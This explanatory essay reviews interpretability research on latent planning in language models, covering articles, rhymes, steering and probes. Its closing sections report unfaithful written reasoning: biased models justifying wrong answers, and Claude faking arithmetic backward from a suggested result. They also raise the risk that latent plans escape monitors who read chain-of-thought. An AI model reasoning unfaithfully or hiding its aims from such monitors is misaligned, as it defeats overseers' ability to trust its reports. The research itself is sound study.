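Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning inside a network's hidden activity. The network must have a representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea (*forward planning*). The same representation must also cause the network to write earlier words that suit the later word or idea (*backward planning*).

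Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin might already be active at the word "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Forward planning is enough to count as foresight as defined here. Backward planning is a stricter test because the target must also affect the steps that lead to it. For example, a waiter picks up an upturned glass with his thumb pointing down so that it will point up once he turns the glass over.

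In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen had models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but a model has to write the article first. If it went by frequency alone, it would write "a", which is much more common. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the other two came in between.

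The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the later word. In a similar task about dogs, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks to translate the models' internal activity into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one idea. When the 14-billion-parameter model reached the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously written it correctly. Multiplying them by five where models had wrongly written "a" made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because models write "a" by default.

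The "accountant" features might be directly associated with "an". To isolate any direct effect, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them again while holding all the other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it would need no plan. They replied that this could hardly explain their success with "is" and "are", since "is 1 dog left" is not a fixed phrase.

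Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the same choice of article in three other models of one to three billion parameters. They first looked for the part of a token's representation that distinguishes vowel sounds from consonant sounds. They trained a simple classifier on words such as "apple" and "banana", where spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It got 129 of 132 exceptions right across the three models.

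Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial tokens and put each into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate. When they changed only the part of the representation that carries the vowel or consonant sound, the models' preference switched from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised which article to use, because the tokens were new. However, each token was already in the Chinese sentence, so this experiment does not show that the models predicted it. Kim and Lee report separately that models predict the next word and use its sound when choosing the article. Their models were much smaller than the Qwen-3 model that succeeded, so there is probably no fixed size at which this ability appears.

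### What Claude represents at a line break

An article usually comes just before its noun, so choosing it requires looking only a word or two ahead. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a longer plan in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

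The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit removed the comparison introduced by "like", so it changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

The researchers also inserted target words. One poem began with a line about moonlight that ended in "light", and the model normally followed it with "Illuminating the peaceful night". After they added features for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line does not rhyme with the first, but it leads naturally to its last word. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried the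 same kind of edit at other tokens too, but only the edit at the line break affected the last word.

These edits are good evidence of both forward and backward planning. They show that a representation of a line's last word, active several words before the model writes it, can change the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without planning the last word. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

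### The same couplet by improvisation

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a downloadable Google model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promoted a particular later word, then suppressed those features. They counted a group of features as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next token and at least one other token before the target word, and removed the target from the text. No group passed. Some features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it", and others to the compulsion in "had to", but those that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word. The researchers therefore think the model improvised.

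Their method could miss a plan for a sound rather than a word. But if they are right, two models completed the same couplet with a suitable rhyme and only one of them represented the rhyme in advance, so a good last line is weak evidence of planning, as is a well-made nest.

Gemma-2-2B seems to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is item 1 in Python because indexing starts at zero. The model wrote the name of the list and then a comma, which left room to specify which item to sort by. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" just before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote the "1", and the program failed its tests. The model switched between planning and improvisation on other tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next.

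### Steering rhymes in many models

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it seemed to do little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line made the model attend to the end of the first line and carry forward the rhyming sound. This is rather like stigmergy, because text the model has already processed supplies the cue when a rhyme is due.

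The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The edit also changed words in the middle of the second line, but these words did not prepare for the new rhyme. When the researchers kept pushing a model towards the new rhyme, the model was just as likely to reach that rhyme from the middle of the original line as from the middle of the altered one.

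A few couplets showed something closer to backward planning. For example, a feature for "night" might become active early enough to lead the model to write "in the night". Plans for a whole line were rare, even in the largest model.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded a model's hidden activity at the end of 85 lines that rhymed with "pain" and 85 that rhymed with "sick". The difference between the two averages gave them a *steering vector*, which they could add to the model's activity to push the model from one rhyme to the other. They did the same with eight more groups of rhyming words, always adding the vector at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the old one.

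Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what was left. The model Gemma2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A reader who saw only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" might well guess "light" without knowing that the line had to rhyme. All the models supplied a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as normal lines led to the original.

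The method also worked on questions with one-word answers. When the researchers steered a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question, it became less likely to write "an" and more likely to write "a" before the noun. They found this effect in all 23 models and concluded that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

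The evidence on articles supports this claim better than the evidence on rhymes. Words that rhyme with "light" include "night" and "bright", so a vector averaged over lines that end in such words may carry a theme as well as a sound. The theme of light could lead the model to write "golden" without representing the last word of the line. Hanna and Ameisen edited features for sounds, which may be why they found less backward planning.

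### Information that a model does not use

All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but the second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing the activity there may be like changing the word itself. A model that improvised would still produce the new rhyme if it attended to that word when it reached the end of the second line.

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token was.

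Ma and Rui then ran each model on a couplet with a different rhyme and copied its activity at one position into the original run. If the model used the information at that position, it should have switched to the other rhyme.

| Largest model in each family | Can a probe read the coming rhyme at the line break? | Effect of copying activity at the line break | Effect of copying activity at the last word |
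|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% switch to the other rhyme | Strong in early layers, then drops sharply |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none | Strong throughout |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none | Strong throughout |

Only the Gemma model used the information at the line break. The information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around the 30th layer. The figure of 63 per cent is rough, because it comes from only five pairs of couplets, and Ma and Rui put the likely range at 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast with the other two models is large. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a marked effect only in this model and in Gemma2 9B.

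The other two models might have information about the rhyme at the line break only because attention copies some activity there from the previous word. A probe could use that copy to predict the rhyme even if no later part of the network used it. In that case, changing the copy would not change the rhyme the model writes.

A probe can also succeed when there is no plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers from the current one, but the model could produce the series by adding two each time.

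This affects how we interpret experiments that only read a model's hidden activity. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, write long lists of guesses at people's heights. The further ahead a number was, the less accurately they could predict it from the hidden activity. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, the predictions improved as the list grew, until the predictions explained about 80 per cent of the variation in one model's numbers and nearly all the variation in the other's.

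Yan and colleagues think a model plans more consistently once the text contains more of its own writing. But they made the models choose the most probable token every time, so the lists might have settled into regular patterns, which would make later numbers easier to predict without any planning. Editing the hidden activity would help distinguish these explanations.

### Distance and unchosen paths

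The task also affects how far ahead a model's hidden activity carries information. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of numbered points. They measured the mutual information between a model's activity before it began its answer and its activity at each later token, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

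In the grammar task, the earlier activity contained only about a fifth as much information about the token ten places further on as about the first token. The information did not decline this way in the path task. When there were two points to fill in between the start and the goal, the earlier activity contained more information about the second point than the first. The model may have worked backwards from the goal, although the second point may just have been easier to identify from the list of connections.

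Each path puzzle had two correct answers and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. After a model had given one correct answer, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked whether its earlier activity had contained information about the other. That activity held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, but only 1.45 times as much on long paths. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 on short paths and 1.8 on long ones.

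The models had therefore encoded something about correct paths that they did not take. But the prompt listed every connection, and a model that had computed which points lay between the start and the goal would have information about both paths without having to compare them or evaluate the second as an option.

Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026) describes another problem with searching for unchosen options. If there are only two paths, a probe that can tell which one the model will take can identify the other by elimination. To prevent this, Sion designed pairs of puzzles in which the model made the same choice both times, but a different one of the two unchosen options led onwards. The probe identified that option 52 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Sion notes that the failure of one probe does not prove that the models lacked the information.

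### Why the plans may be so short

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting easier ways to predict text. Backward planning is especially hard to learn because the model needs a different method for each kind of target. Learning to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow does not help it learn to build a line that ends in "rabbit". Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma2 9B used different attention connections for rhymes and for answers. Planning in these models seems to be a collection of separate skills, somewhat like James's long list of instincts, rather than one general ability.

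Training on human text may also reduce the need to plan. Suppose a model gives "a" a high probability where the text has "an accountant". The training program corrects the model for that one token, then shows it the real "an" before it predicts the next word, so the model never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model learns from rewards for its own writing, because its early mistakes then affect the rest of the text.

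The targets in these experiments were all small, such as a noun, a rhyme or a digit in a program, and the model reached most of them within a line. Most of the models were small enough for researchers to download and edit, and none of the studies covers the strongest systems of 2026. Within a model family, larger models generally planned more, so larger systems may plan further ahead. But size alone does not guarantee planning, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the information at its line break and the much smaller Gemma model did.

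### Plans that a model writes down

Current systems often write out a plan or reasoning steps before they answer or act. The model produces each token from the text so far, including these steps, so they can easily influence what follows. By the definition used here, a written plan is foresight only if it helps bring about the result it describes. The model might instead have already been going to produce that result and have written the plan to fit.

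Maar and colleagues cite experiments that suggest a language model's conclusion can shape the written reasoning that appears to lead to it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations that supported those answers. Chen and colleagues reported similar behaviour in newer reasoning models in 2025.

Maar and colleagues treat this as latent planning, arguing that the model must have had the answer in its hidden activity before it wrote the explanation. But if the suggested answer is in the prompt, the model could attend to it again at each step, as the Qwen-3 models attended to the end of the first line when they needed a rhyme. To find out which it does, researchers would need the same kind of editing as in the rhyme experiments.

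A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, compares Claude's faked arithmetic with its rhymes. In both cases, the model starts with an ending and then produces steps that lead to it. For example, if a user suggests that five times some hard-to-calculate quantity is 4, a model can work backwards from 4 and write that the quantity is 0.8 without calculating it. Its written working would still look like a calculation that arrived at 4.

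Latent planning is a practical concern for people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a system with strong latent planning could pursue an aim that does not appear in its written plan. Hanna and Ameisen raise this risk, though they saw little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models.

Researchers could test whether a plan for a series of actions controls those actions by letting a system write a plan, changing one step, and having the system continue from the altered version. Experiments in which a suggested answer shapes the explanation do not test this. Suppose the plan is to copy a file to one folder and then delete the original, and the researchers change the folder's name in the plan. If the system uses the new folder, the written plan is guiding it, much as the stored list of heights guides a TERMES robot. If it uses the old one, something else must be determining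 where the file goes, such as the user's original request or a plan in the system's hidden activity.
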